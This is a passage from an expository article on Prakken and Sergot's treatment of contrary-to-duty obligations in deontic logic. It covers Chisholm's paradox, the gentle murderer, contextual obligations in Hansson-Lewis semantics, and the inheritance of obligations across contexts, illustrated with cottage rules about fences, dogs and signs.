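# Prakken and Sergot on contrary-to-duty obligations

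## The puzzles and why standard deontic logic fails on them

A contrary-to-duty obligation is one that applies when someone has broken another obligation. Everyday morality and law rely on such obligations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* lists the duties to apologize to a friend one has hurt and to pay a fine for returning books late. One of the best-known examples among logicians is the gentle murderer, which J. W. Forrester published in 1984. In this example, Smith ought not to kill, but if he does kill, he ought to kill gently. Most people see no conflict between these two rules. Yet in the standard system of deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, they lead to a contradiction once Smith kills.

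Henry Prakken, a researcher in computing and law at the Free University Amsterdam, and Marek Sergot, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, worked on this problem in the 1990s. They presented "Contrary-to-duty imperatives, defeasibility and violability" at the Second International Workshop on deontic logic and computer science in Oslo in 1994, and extended it into a journal article, "Contrary-to-duty obligations", in 1996. Their 1997 chapter, "Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations", repairs and partly replaces the system of the earlier papers.

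### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic (SDL) grew out of a 1951 paper by Georg Henrik von Wright. Its central symbol is O, and OA means "A is obligatory". Logicians use possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, to explain when such a formula is true. In McNamara and Prakken's *Introduction*, each world has a set of ideal alternatives, which are worlds where things go as they should by the first world's norms. OA is true in a world if A holds in all of its ideal alternatives. PA, "A is permitted", is true if A holds in at least one of them. A world need not be among its own ideal alternatives, so SDL can represent a violation as a world where OA is true but A is false.

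Several rules follow from this picture. Under closure under consequence, if A logically implies B, then OA implies OB, because A holds in every ideal world and B holds wherever A does. Under axiom D, obligations cannot conflict. OA and O¬A (where ¬ means "not") cannot both be true, because every world has at least one ideal alternative, and A cannot both hold and fail there. OA and OB together imply O(A ∧ B), an obligation to bring about both. Finally, under deontic detachment, if A is obligatory and "if A then B" is obligatory, then B is obligatory.

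SDL uses the weak "if … then" of elementary logic, written →. A → B is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. That feature causes much of the trouble with Chisholm's example.

### Chisholm's four sentences

Roderick Chisholm set the problem in 1963 with a story about a man, usually called Jones, whose neighbours need help.

1. It ought to be that Jones goes to help his neighbours.
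2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he lets them know by telling them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. The most literal translation into SDL is O(go), O(go → tell), ¬go → O(¬tell) and ¬go. The first two formulas imply O(tell) by deontic detachment, and the last two imply O(¬tell) by ordinary logic. Together, O(tell) and O(¬tell) contradict axiom D, so the translation is inconsistent.

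In this translation, the O governs the whole conditional in sentence 2 but only its second half in sentence 3. This difference is not the source of the problem, because each sentence can be written either way and all four combinations fail.

| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(go → tell) | ¬go → O(¬tell) | The set is inconsistent |
| O(go → tell) | O(¬go → ¬tell) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
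| go → O(tell) | ¬go → O(¬tell) | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
| go → O(tell) | O(¬go → ¬tell) | Sentences 2 and 3 are both redundant |

In the second row, sentence 1 requires that Jones goes in every ideal world, so any conditional that begins "if he does not go" is trivially true in those worlds. O(¬go → ¬tell) is therefore true, but so is O(¬go → tell), and the formula gives Jones no guidance about telling. In the third row, the fact that he stays at home makes "if he goes, he ought to tell" true, but it also makes "if he goes, he ought to burn their house down" true.

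Van der Torre (1997), in *Reasoning about Obligations*, reports James Tomberlin's objection that requiring the four sentences to be independent begs the question, and adds that a stricter conditional than → would remove the redundancy anyway. For van der Torre, the harder question is whether to allow deontic detachment. The alternative is factual detachment, which infers an unconditional obligation from a conditional one and the truth of its condition. Each looks reasonable alone, but together they oblige Jones both to tell and not to tell. McNamara and Prakken point out that a logician who only replaces → with another conditional must still give up one of them. Logicians still test new systems on Chisholm's sentences, as *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) does with a logic-programming language.

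### The gentle murderer

Forrester's example is simpler and doesn't need deontic detachment. Its premises are O(¬kill), kill → O(kill gently), and kill. The second and third give O(kill gently). Killing gently logically implies killing, so closure under consequence gives O(kill), which means that Smith ought to kill. This contradicts the first premise by axiom D.

Moving the O to the front of the conditional doesn't help here, just as it didn't with Jones. Gabbay and Straßer (2010), in *Reactive Standard Deontic Logic*, word the second rule that way, as an obligation that if Smith murders Jones, he murders him gently. In SDL this formula follows from the ban on murder, since no ideal world contains a murder. So does an obligation that if Smith murders Jones, he murders him brutally. Gabbay and Straßer remark that researchers in the field now call SDL "silly deontic logic".

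### An odd conclusion and an impossible one

Repplinger (2010) works through the 1996 article's two further examples in *Contrary-to-duty Obligations*, a set of teaching slides on the article. In one, you ought to keep your promise; if you have not kept it, you ought to apologise; and you have not kept it. This set is consistent in SDL but has a problematic consequence. The broken promise yields O(apologise), the original O(keep) still holds, and together they imply O(keep ∧ apologise).

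Prakken and Sergot named this result the pragmatic oddity. In the passage van der Torre quotes, they object that in all ideal versions of the world "you keep your promise and you apologize for not keeping it", which nobody who states the three sentences in English means. According to McNamara and Prakken, Chisholm's set has the same defect, since Jones ends up with both a duty to go and a duty to behave as someone who is not going should.

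The oddity shows that consistency alone is too low a standard for judging solutions. Van der Torre uses it to argue against any approach that treats contrary-to-duty puzzles as conflicts and resolves them by setting one obligation aside, because here the conclusion is wrong even though there is no conflict to resolve.

The other example turns the oddity into a contradiction. Woody and Mia should not meet. If they meet, they should embrace. They do meet, and they can embrace only if they meet. As before, the facts yield O(embrace), which combines with the original prohibition to give O(¬meet ∧ embrace). This is consistent in SDL alone, because embracing without meeting is impossible in practice but not a contradiction in logic. Prakken and Sergot therefore add the operators □ ("it is necessary that") and ◇ ("it is possible that"), and require every ideal world to be a possible one. It follows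 that ought implies can (OA implies ◇A). So it must be possible for Woody and Mia to embrace without meeting, which contradicts the last premise. The promise example avoids this contradiction only because none of its premises rules out apologising for a promise one has kept.

Giving up "ought implies can", which a critic could blame instead, would leave the promise example as odd as before and the gentle murderer still inconsistent. The principle does have doubters. Van der Torre cites Jaakko Hintikka, who saw no real consensus behind it and advised logicians not to try to rescue it.

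### Four repairs

The most natural response is to separate the obligations in time. In the temporal logics of Åqvist and Hoepelman and of van Eck, possible courses of events form a branching tree, and you can no longer reach branches that split off in the past. Suppose the promise was for Friday. Until then you ought to keep it. If you have broken it by Saturday, you didn't keep it in any course of events still open to you, so the old obligation has lapsed and only the duty to apologise remains.

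This repair works for promises, but Prakken and Sergot answer that it fails for the gentle murderer, because the killing and its gentleness happen at the same time. The killing is not yet unavoidable at that moment, and if it were, Smith could not then have an obligation to refrain. Their other counterexample comes from the rules for a holiday cottage, under which there must be no fence, but if there is one, it must be white. The fence and its colour exist at the same time, and Gabbay and Straßer observe that the owner can still take the fence down, whereas nobody can undo a murder. The repair fails for Chisholm's story for a different reason: Jones would have to tell his neighbours before he sets out. McNamara and Prakken note that deciding to stay at home does not make it unalterable that he will.

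Repplinger doubts the 1996 article's counterexamples to temporal solutions but finds more merit in its objection that such solutions lose the contrary-to-duty character of the second obligation. The objection seems fair, because if the first duty lapses before the second begins, nobody is ever subject to both, and the second is simply a new duty.

In 1997 Prakken and Sergot withdrew their earlier view that temporal logics deal adequately with the cases where the times differ. Suppose I ought to go to my neighbour's birthday party and, some days later, ought to pay my taxes. I miss the party. None of the futures that were ideal beforehand is still possible, so the logic has to select a new set of ideal futures. Surely I should still pay my taxes in all of them, but the standard temporal treatment doesn't specify how to choose the new set to ensure this.

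A second repair, which Prakken and Sergot trace to Castañeda and to Meyer, distinguishes acts from states of affairs. The condition of a conditional obligation describes a state (the promise is broken), while its content is an act (apologise), so the logic can treat them differently. This does not help when both are acts, as with killing and killing gently, or when both are states, as with "there is a fence" and "there is a white fence". The fence example is the same sort of puzzle as the killing one. A white fence is a fence, so the derivation that gave Smith a duty to kill also gives the cottage owner a duty to have a fence.

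Castañeda's work also inspired a subtler diagnosis of Forrester's case, which McNamara and Prakken describe. On this diagnosis, the "ought" applies only to the gentleness and the killing is treated as a circumstance, so no duty to kill follows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, lists Castañeda's solution among those that still produce the pragmatic oddity in the promise example.

Since the gentle murderer depends on closure under consequence, one could give closure up. An independent reason to do so is that, as Alf Ross noticed in 1941, closure takes us from "you ought to mail this letter" to "you ought to mail it or burn it". Some philosophers, including Castañeda, answer that the inference is merely unhelpful, because people normally make the strongest statement they can, so nobody who knows you must mail the letter would say the weaker thing. Prakken and Sergot defend closure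 because we need it to infer from a law against killing that killing by strangling is forbidden too. They would accept restricting closure, but not removing it.

This repair also faces a technical problem. If we drop closure but still allow obligations to be combined, O(¬kill) and O(kill gently) yield an obligation to kill gently while not killing. That is a contradiction, and SDL does not allow contradictions to be obligatory. Woody and Mia's predicament also comes from combining obligations and does not depend on closure. A logician who drops closure therefore has to weaken the rule for combining obligations as well.

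The last repair drops axiom D and lets obligations conflict. Some logicians want this anyway, to represent moral dilemmas. McNamara and Prakken knew of nobody who had offered it as a solution to Chisholm's or Forrester's puzzle. That is unsurprising, because a person in a dilemma does wrong whatever he does, while Smith can satisfy every rule in the example by not killing anyone.

Dropping axiom D also gives poor formal results. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a formalisation on Chisholm's pattern still yields two opposed obligations, though they no longer count as a contradiction. If the other rules of SDL stay in place, these combine into an obligation to do something impossible. Everything follows logically from an impossibility, so by closure everything becomes both obligatory and forbidden. The pragmatic oddity also remains. Prakken and Sergot prefer to keep the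 axiom as a requirement of rationality on systems of rules, and to handle real dilemmas by placing the deontic logic inside a non-monotonic one. There, new information can overturn earlier conclusions, and a contradiction need not make everything derivable.

Prakken and Sergot, like David Lewis and others before them, trace the problem to the way SDL divides worlds into ideal and non-ideal without distinguishing among the non-ideal ones. "If you kill, kill gently" means that among the non-ideal worlds where Smith kills, those where he kills gently are better than the rest. But the operator O refers only to ideal worlds, and Smith kills in none of them.

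## Obligations that presuppose a violation

Prakken and Sergot's own proposal builds on this idea that some non-ideal worlds are better than others. Before ranking the worlds, they had to settle how a secondary obligation relates to the broken primary obligation, and they used a longer version of the holiday cottage rules to do so.

1. Fences are forbidden.
2. If there is a fence, it must be white.
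3. A cottage by the sea may have a fence.

Rule 2 is the contrary-to-duty obligation, and rule 3 is an exception to rule 1. Suppose the authorities fine owners for each rule they break.

| Cottage | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inland, no fence | The owner complies | Does not arise | None |
| Inland, white fence | The owner breaks it | The owner complies | For having a fence |
| Inland, red fence | The owner breaks it | The owner breaks it | For having a fence and for its colour |
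| By the sea, fence of any colour | Does not apply | Does not apply | None |

The inland owner with a white fence and the seaside owner both have a fence, and neither has broken rule 2. The seaside owner has no violation to put right, but the inland owner owes a fine because painting the fence white limits the damage without making the fence legal.

Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) encode the example as a logic program in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* and conclude that the seaside fence need not be white, even though the wording of rule 2 mentions only fences. Rule 2 regulates a breach of rule 1, and a fence by the sea is not a breach, so in their program the seaside exception switches off both rules. If the authorities wanted every fence in the area to be white for the sake of appearance, rule 2 would be an ordinary conditional rule instead of a contrary-to-duty one.

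### A violation is not an exception

In the early 1990s some researchers tried to solve the contrary-to-duty puzzles with non-monotonic logic, which suits rules that have exceptions. McCarty (1994) analysed Chisholm's paradox by writing deontic rules with explicit exceptions and combining them with a system for default reasoning. Ryu and Lee took a similar approach in *Deontic Logic Viewed as Defeasible Reasoning*. As Prakken and Sergot describe these proposals, the secondary obligation defeats the primary one. Once someone violates the primary obligation, deriving the secondary obligation prevents the primary one from being derived, so the two are never derived together and cannot contradict each other.

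On this treatment, the ban on fences no longer applies to an inland owner with a white fence, just as it does not apply to an owner by the sea, so neither can be fined. Prakken and Sergot reply that breaking a rule does not stop it from applying. Hatschka and colleagues make the same point by rewording rule 2 as an exception, "There may be a fence if it is white". This version permits white fences, whereas under the original rules a white fence is only better than a red one.

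Real defeat occurs in an example based on W. D. Ross's 1930 account of prima facie duties. I have promised to visit a friend for tea, but my mother falls ill and needs me to do her shopping. I have to weigh the two duties, and if the duty to my mother is weightier, I ought to do the shopping, all things considered. By contrast, the ban on killing and the rule about killing gently both apply to Smith, the gentle murderer, and he doesn't have to weigh them. A court can punish him for the killing however gently he did it.

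Prakken and Sergot allow that defeasible reasons can support a secondary obligation. Suppose I should not mention a friend's personal problem in his presence, but I do. There may be reasons to apologise and reasons to let the matter rest, and I have to weigh them. Whichever obligation results still presupposes that I mentioned the problem, and it does not excuse my having done so.

A secondary obligation is easily mistaken for an exception because it meets the usual test for one. Parent and van der Torre (2017), in *Detachment in Normative Systems*, explain the test with table manners. You ought not to eat with your fingers, but if someone serves you asparagus, you ought to. The asparagus rule overrides the general one because the two conflict and its condition is more specific. The rule "if there is a fence, it must be white" meets the same test, since it conflicts with "there must be no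 fence" and has a more specific condition. A program that relied on this test alone would treat the white-fence rule as an exception.

Parent and van der Torre give a version of the test that also requires the overriding rule's condition to be compatible with what the other rule requires. You can be served asparagus and still not eat with your fingers, so the asparagus rule meets this requirement. Rule 2 applies only when there is a fence, which is incompatible with rule 1's requirement that there be no fence, so rule 2 does not override rule 1. A cottage can be by the sea and have no fence, so the seaside rule still counts as an exception.

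Van der Torre (1994), in *Violated obligations in a defeasible deontic logic*, also argued that a violated obligation differs fundamentally from a defeated one. In the terms of *Cancelling and overshadowing* (1995), one obligation can cancel another, but violating an obligation only overshadows it. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) still illustrates the distinction with a fence example in which owning a dog is the exception.

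Repplinger calls Prakken and Sergot's argument "somewhat shaky" but doesn't explain why. A defender of McCarty might suggest recording the breach before setting the rule aside, so that the inland owner still pays. But there is a breach to record only if rule 1 binds the inland owner, as Prakken and Sergot argue it does.

### Obligations relative to a context

If both rules bind the inland owner, the logic needs another way to keep them consistent. Prakken and Sergot make each obligation relative to a context, the situation the obligation presupposes. They write O[B]A for "given context B, it ought to be that A". The rules about killing become O(¬kill) and O[kill](kill gently).

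Prakken and Sergot take their notion of context from Risto Hilpinen, who described it as the acts or situations that people regard as settled when they decide what to do. Someone deciding how to kill takes it for granted that he will kill. A legislator can anticipate this and make rules for people who think that way, but has no duty to respect their choice and can still forbid the killing.

The 1996 article interprets O[B]A by adding a function d to SDL. For any world w and context B, d(B, w) is the set of best alternatives to w as judged from B. O[B]A is true at w exactly when A holds at every world in that set. An ordinary obligation OA is shorthand for O[⊤]A, where ⊤ is a tautology and so presupposes nothing.

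Repplinger lists the restrictions on this function. Two simple ones are that the alternatives must be possible worlds and that there must be at least one alternative if the context is not empty. The article also introduces each secondary obligation through an "if … then" conditional, written ⇒, that allows factual detachment. The cottage rule becomes fence ⇒ O[fence](white), so the obligation arises only in worlds that have a fence.

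This semantics does not explain what makes one alternative better than another, or even require the alternatives judged from B to be worlds where B holds. Further restrictions have to supply both, and the restrictions on how obligations pass between contexts turned out to have a flaw. In 1997 Prakken and Sergot therefore switched to an older approach, in which an ordering of worlds from better to worse determines the obligations.

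Bengt Hansson introduced that approach in 1969 and David Lewis developed it in 1974. Hansson described his two-place obligations as "secondary, reparational obligations". Lewis's informal example also has a contrary-to-duty form: you ought not to be robbed, but given that you have been robbed, you ought to be helped.

In the 1997 system, each world w has a set of accessible worlds, which are the ones possible from w, and an ordering that says which worlds are at least as good as which others. O[B]A is true at w if two conditions hold:

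- B holds in at least one accessible world.
- A holds in all the best accessible worlds where B holds.

A B-world is among the best if no accessible B-world is strictly better. To cover orderings in which worlds get better without end, Prakken and Sergot use a more general condition, that some accessible world with both B and A is better than every accessible world with B but without A. Unlike Lewis, they do not assume that every two worlds are comparable, so if two worlds each break a different rule, neither has to be better than the other.

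Three worlds are enough to show that the gentle murderer example is now consistent. In the best world Smith does not kill, in the next he kills gently, and in the worst he kills brutally. O(¬kill) is true because he does not kill in the best world. O[kill](kill gently) is true because he kills gently in the better of the two worlds where he kills. If he does kill, the actual world is one of those two, and both obligations still hold.

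The step that caused the contradiction in SDL can still be made. Killing gently implies killing, so O[kill](kill gently) gives O[kill](kill). But this obligation belongs to the context in which Smith kills, and it doesn't contradict O(¬kill), which has no such context. The rules of SDL still hold within any one possible context, so Smith cannot have both a duty to kill gently and a duty not to kill gently, given that he kills. Obligations are also still closed under consequence, so a ban on killing still forbids strangling.

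### When a secondary obligation takes full effect

Factual detachment fails in this system. We cannot infer O(kill gently) from O[kill](kill gently) and the fact that Smith kills. O(kill gently) is about the best of all accessible worlds, and Smith's killing in the actual world does not change which worlds those are.

Prakken and Sergot replace factual detachment with strong factual detachment, which infers OA from O[B]A and □B. If □B is true, B holds in every accessible world, so the best accessible worlds where B holds are the best accessible worlds overall. Whatever ought to be the case given B therefore ought to be the case without qualification. The difference between contextual and ordinary obligations disappears only when □B is true.

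For the promise due on Friday, both O(keep) and O[¬keep](apologise) hold at first. Breaking the promise adds ¬keep, but O(apologise) does not yet follow. By Saturday nothing can undo the breach, so □¬keep replaces O(keep) and O(apologise) follows. A logic with dates, such as van Eck's, can state the Friday and Saturday obligations together.

The □ in this rule means that nothing can change the fact, not that someone has decided on it. A cottage owner who is determined to have a fence can use the rule about white fences to decide what paint to buy, but the ban still binds him because he could take the fence down. Prakken and Sergot call the owner's attitude subjective settledness and the unalterability of a fact objective settledness. McNamara and Prakken note that Carmo and Jones developed a different account, in which an agent's decisions can settle a matter even though other actions remain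 open.

The secondary obligation in the timeless examples therefore never takes full effect while the primary one holds. Once it is settled that Smith kills, the duty not to kill no longer holds. Normally it is then also settled whether he kills gently, so the rule about killing gently can no longer guide him. While he can still refrain from killing, both rules apply, and Prakken and Sergot see no reason to call only one of them his actual obligation.

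Some logicians had read Hansson and Lewis's systems as logics of prima facie duties. That reading would require factual detachment to hold at least by default, so that we could infer OA from O[B]A and B unless something blocked the inference. Prakken and Sergot object that this would restore the conflict between the rule against killing and the rule about killing gently, and we would then have to decide which one prevails. They also doubt that the semantics could support the inference, because the only way they can see to do it is to assume that the actual world is as good as the premises allow. From that assumption and the fact that Smith kills, we could infer that he does kill gently, but not that he ought to.

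### Does the logic make every fact obligatory?

In the 1997 semantics, O[A]A is true for every possible A, because the best worlds where A holds are all worlds where A holds. For example, given that Smith kills, it ought to be that he kills. Critics often treat this as a fatal flaw. If O[A]A meant "if A is the case, then A ought to be the case", every crime would become a duty once someone committed it. In the 1996 semantics, O[A]A need not be true, because the alternatives picked out for a context can lie outside that context.

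Prakken and Sergot accept that the criticism would succeed against a logic of ordinary conditional obligations. But in a logic of contextual obligations, O[A]A means only that A holds in the best worlds where A holds. They consider this no worse than SDL's rule that tautologies are obligatory. Nobody could violate such an obligation, since that would require a world where A is both true and false. O[A]A yields the unconditional OA only when □A holds, and they see nothing odd in calling something obligatory if it is unalterably true.

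In *Why be Afraid of Identity?*, the logician Xavier Parent defends this reply. Inferring OA from A would break Hume's law, the principle that no "ought" follows from an "is". The logic allows only the inference from □A to OA, and Parent considers this harmless because in that case nobody can change A. He concedes that the result sounds odd.

Carmo and Jones think that inferring OA from □A is worse than odd, because a genuine obligation must be possible to violate. If we added this requirement to the logic as a law, OA would imply ◇¬A. Since □A implies OA, □A would then imply ◇¬A, which contradicts it. Parent answers that people who state an obligation suggest that it can be violated, but their words don't logically imply this. Someone who says "some guests have left" suggests that not all have, though the sentence would be true if they all had. Similarly, someone who says that A ought to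 be the case suggests that A is not already unalterable, since otherwise they would have made the stronger statement □A. This explains why the inference sounds odd, but anyone who wants a list of duties that people can break will have to check separately that ◇¬A holds.

The defence also depends on Prakken and Sergot's definition of OA as O[⊤]A, an obligation that presupposes nothing about the world. Parent considers two other definitions under which any fact A would imply OA after all.

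- Von Wright made OA relative to a complete description of the actual world. Parent objects that OA would then also imply A, so nobody could ever break an obligation.
- Lennart Åqvist counted A as obligatory if some true state of affairs makes it so. Parent objects that, under rules requiring a warning sign for a dog and no sign otherwise, an owner who breaks a ban on dogs could have a duty to put up a sign and a duty not to.

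Parent and van der Torre identify another drawback of O[A]A. If it holds whenever A is possible, then O[fence](¬fence) must be false, so the fact that the fence is forbidden cannot be stated within the context of having a fence. Prakken and Sergot can still express the violation outside that context, by stating O(¬fence) together with the fact that there is a fence.

### A dog and a warning sign

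The distinction between contextual and conditional obligations gives Prakken and Sergot a new way to formalise Chisholm's puzzle. They use a version in which everything happens at the same time:

1. Dogs are forbidden.
2. If there is no dog, a warning sign is forbidden.
3. If there is a dog, a warning sign is required.

Prakken and Sergot translate these rules as O(¬dog), ¬dog ⇒ O(¬sign) and O[dog](sign). The set remains consistent when we add the fact that there is a dog. Rule 3 needs a context because it is a contrary-to-duty obligation. Rule 2 is a primary obligation that depends on a plain fact. If there happens to be no dog, there must be no sign, whether or not someone could still bring a dog to the cottage.

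Writing rule 2 as O[¬dog](¬sign) would make the conditionals match, but it would give the wrong result for an owner who has a dog. Deontic detachment is valid in the 1997 logic, so O(¬dog) and O[¬dog](¬sign) together imply O(¬sign). The owner would then break a rule by putting up the sign that rule 3 requires. Under Prakken and Sergot's translation, rule 2 has no effect when there is a dog, and the owner pays a fine for the dog but not for the sign.

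McNamara and Prakken report that Andrew Jones and Ingmar Pörn, in earlier work on Chisholm's puzzle, wanted both conditionals to have the same logical form. Prakken and Sergot reject this requirement because one conditional is a primary rule and the other a secondary rule. They add that the temporal logics of van Eck and of Åqvist and Hoepelman also treat the two conditionals differently.

Critics who want factual detachment object that O(sign) does not follow, even though there is a dog and the rules require a sign if there is a dog. Van Eck asked how we could take a conditional obligation seriously if it never led to an unconditional one, and Parent agrees that a logic with no detachment at all would be of little practical use. Strong factual detachment only partly meets this concern. As Carmo and Jones object, the owner acquires an unconditional duty to put up a sign only when the duty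 to have no dog no longer holds. Parent replies that this is how it should be, since by then the dog is unavoidable. But that reply doesn't cover an owner who could give the dog away and chooses to keep it. In that case, the logic implies that there ought to be a sign given the dog, and it can identify a missing sign as a breach of rule 3, but the only unconditional duty it gives is to have no dog.

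Allowing factual detachment would supply the missing O(sign), but it would also bring back the pragmatic oddity. O(sign) and O(¬dog) would together give O(¬dog ∧ sign), an obligation to have no dog and also to have a sign warning of one.

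## Which other rules still bind after a violation

A person who breaks one rule must normally still obey the others. For example, an owner who keeps a forbidden dog still may not put up a forbidden fence. The basic form of the 1997 logic doesn't guarantee this. It puts the rule for a violation in a separate context, which makes that rule consistent with the primary obligation, but also with every other rule, even one it clashes with. Prakken and Sergot illustrate the problem with a set of rules they call the considerate assassin.

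1. You must not kill.
2. If you kill, you must offer a cigarette first.
3. You must not offer cigarettes.

In symbols, the rules are O(¬kill), O[kill](offer) and O(¬offer). In the Hansson-Lewis semantics, rule 2 means that in the best worlds where you kill, you offer a cigarette first. The three rules are then consistent, because rules 1 and 3 describe the ideal worlds, where nobody kills or offers cigarettes, and rule 2 describes worlds that are already bad.

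Rule 2 could also mean that, of the worlds where you kill, you offer a cigarette in those most like the ideal ones. This stronger reading contradicts rule 3, because killing without offering a cigarette is closer to the ideal than killing and offering one. Prakken and Sergot find nothing incoherent in the weaker reading, but they want a logic that can also express the stronger one. On the stronger reading, a legislator who makes rules for killers can ignore the ban on killing, which has already been broken, but must respect every other rule in force.

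Their cottage version has the same form: there must be no dog, if there is a dog there must be a sign, and there must be no sign. Most people would treat the rule requiring a sign as an exception to the ban on signs, so Prakken and Sergot stipulate that the authorities have ruled out exceptions. The rules are then inconsistent with the assumption that there could be a dog. In a passage that van der Torre quotes from the 1996 article, they accept that someone might resolve the assassin's conflict by making the cigarette rule an exception. They regard that as a separate issue from detecting the conflict, which the logic has to do first.

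This requirement rules out the methods that researchers in default reasoning use to extend a general statement to specific cases wherever no conflict results. Van der Torre tries one of them, Judea Pearl's System Z, on the cigarette rules and finds that it does not extend the ban on cigarettes to the killing context. Such methods never make a consistent set of premises inconsistent, so they cannot expose the clash.

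### Up and Down

The 1996 article links obligations in different contexts through two principles. Repplinger states them in their simplest form, where PB means that B is permitted:

- **Up:** PB → (O[B]A → OA)
- **Down:** (◇(A ∧ B) ∧ ¬□(¬A → B)) → (OA → O[B]A)

Up turns an obligation in a permitted context into a general obligation. It is meant to stop contexts from introducing new obligations for no reason. Suppose the rules require white paint given a fence, but don't require white paint in general. Up then implies that fences are forbidden, because otherwise the paint requirement would be general.

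The 1997 semantics supports only a weaker principle: if B is permitted and O[B]A holds, then A is permitted. For example, the best worlds might include one with a white fence and one with neither a fence nor paint. Fences would then be permitted and would have to be white, but there would be no general obligation to use white paint.

Down passes a general obligation into a more specific context, which Prakken and Sergot call down inheritance. It must be possible to comply with the obligation within the context and to break it outside the context. If every breach falls within the context, the context already covers the obligation's violation, so the obligation is not inherited.

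| General obligation | Can a killer comply? | Can someone who doesn't kill break it? | Does it bind killers under Down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not kill | No | No | No |
| Do not kill gently | Yes, by killing brutally | No | No |
| Do not offer cigarettes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

By closure under consequence, the ban on killing implies a ban on killing gently. If the implied ban still applied to killers, it would contradict their duty to kill gently. The second condition prevents this, which keeps the gentle murderer example consistent. The ban on offering cigarettes does still apply to killers, which gives O[kill](¬offer). This contradicts O[kill](offer), as Prakken and Sergot intended.

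Down can also handle violations of secondary obligations. In an example Repplinger works through, children should not cycle on the street, but if they do, they should keep to the left, and if they don't keep to the left, they should at least keep to the extreme right. Children who are cycling on the street, but not on the left, can no longer follow either of the first two rules. Down passes neither rule into that context, and the duty to keep to the extreme right applies there without contradiction.

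However, van der Torre pointed out to Prakken and Sergot that Down's conditions also allow the wrong obligations. His thesis extends the gentle murderer example with an unrelated duty to buy pears.

1. O(¬kill) implies O(¬kill gently), by closure.
2. This combines with O(pears) to give O(¬kill gently ∧ pears).
3. A killer can comply with the combined obligation by killing brutally and buying pears. Someone who kills nobody can break it by not buying pears. Both conditions hold, so Down gives O[kill](¬kill gently ∧ pears).
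4. By closure, this implies O[kill](¬kill gently), which contradicts the duty to kill gently.

The rule about fruit therefore makes the gentle murderer example inconsistent. Repplinger reports that the 1996 article suggests an ad hoc repair, though Prakken and Sergot would prefer to index each obligation by its origin. Van der Torre and Tan use labels similarly in *Contextual Deontic Logic*. Each derived obligation has a list of what the rules it was derived from require, and it can be applied in a new context only if that context is compatible with the whole list. The combined obligation in step 2 has "do not kill" on its list, so it doesn't carry over to killers. Van der Torre and Tan acknowledge that this labelled system is limited because it has no semantics.

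### Why Down cannot be repaired

In 1997 Prakken and Sergot proved that no Hansson-Lewis logic can accept Down unless it gives up independent obligations altogether. Suppose a cottage owner must have no dog and no fence, but can in practice have either, both or neither. Suppose also that the context is one in which the owner obeys exactly one ban.

1. The owner can obey the ban on dogs in this context, by having only a fence. The owner can also break it outside the context, by having both a dog and a fence. Down therefore gives "no dog" in this context.
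2. By the same reasoning, Down gives "no fence" in this context.
3. Obligations in the same context combine, so an owner who obeys exactly one ban ought to obey both.
4. That is impossible, and the logic does not allow impossible obligations.

Therefore, if Down held, then for any two obligations, either obeying one would guarantee obeying the other, or breaking both would be impossible. The choice of context matters because if the context were "the owner does not obey both bans", every breach of either ban would fall within it, and Down's second condition would block the inheritance.

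The proof uses only the rule for combining obligations and the principle that ought implies can, and makes no assumption about how the worlds are ordered. Prakken and Sergot say that it generalises to other versions of Down's conditions. Whether an obligation should pass into a context depends on all the other obligations that might also pass into it, so for any condition a logician writes down, a further obligation could interfere.

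### Ranking worlds by the rules they break

Prakken and Sergot therefore tried to derive inheritance from the ordering of worlds. They adapted a technique Mark Ryan had developed for default reasoning, and ranked worlds by the obligations they violate. Obligations from a more general context take precedence over those from a more specific one, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before their second.

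More exactly, world v is at least as good as world u if at least one of these conditions holds for every context:

- Every obligation of that context that v violates, u violates too.
- There is a more general context where u violates all the obligations that v violates and at least one more.

The dog and sign rules show how this works.

| World | No dog | No sign | Given a dog, a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
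| No dog, no sign | Obeyed | Obeyed | Does not arise |
| No dog, sign | Obeyed | Broken | Does not arise |
| Dog, no sign | Broken | Obeyed | Broken |
| Dog, sign | Broken | Broken | Obeyed |

Suppose the only rules are "no dog" and "given a dog, a sign". The two worlds without a dog are best, a dog with a sign comes next, and a dog without a sign is worst. The contextual rule affects only how the worlds with a dog are ranked against each other.

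Suppose the only rules are "no dog" and "no sign". The world with neither is best and the world with both is worst. The other two worlds each break a different rule, so neither is better than the other. Of the two worlds with a dog, the one without a sign is better, so the ban on signs still binds an owner who has a dog.

If all three rules are in force, the general rules again make a dog without a sign better than a dog with one, because a dog alone breaks one general rule and a dog with a sign breaks two. But the contextual rule requires the opposite order, so no ranking of this kind can make all three rules true. The set is therefore inconsistent, as it should be on the stronger reading.

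The ranking also avoids the impossible result about the dog and the fence. If the owner obeys exactly one of those bans, the world with only a dog and the world with only a fence both count as best. Neither ban is obeyed in both worlds, so neither is an obligation in that context.

Inheritance requires changing the third sentence of the timeless Chisholm set to dog ⇒ O[dog](sign), so that the contextual rule arises only if there is a dog.

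### Poodles and explicit obligations

At first Prakken and Sergot let every true obligation affect the ranking of worlds, including obligations that follow from others. They then proved that if A is obligatory and can be fulfilled in context B, ¬A cannot be obligatory in B. For ¬A to be obligatory there, some B-world that violates A would have to be better than every B-world that fulfils it. This is impossible because A is obligatory in the most general context, so no obligation takes precedence over it and nothing can make up for violating it.

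This result is right for the assassin but wrong for the gentle murderer. The ban on killing implies a ban on killing gently, and a killer can comply with the ban on killing gently by killing brutally. By the theorem, gentleness then cannot be obligatory in the context where the killer kills. Prakken and Sergot call the result surprising, and it led them to reconsider which obligations should count. They explain their answer with another set of cottage rules.

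1. There must be no dog.
2. If there is a dog, it must be a poodle.
3. There must be no poodle.

Rules 1 and 2 have the same form as the gentle murderer example and seem consistent. Adding rule 3 seems to make them inconsistent, because rule 2 now conflicts with another stated prohibition, as the assassin's cigarette rule does. But a poodle is a dog, so rule 3 only states explicitly what already follows from rule 1.

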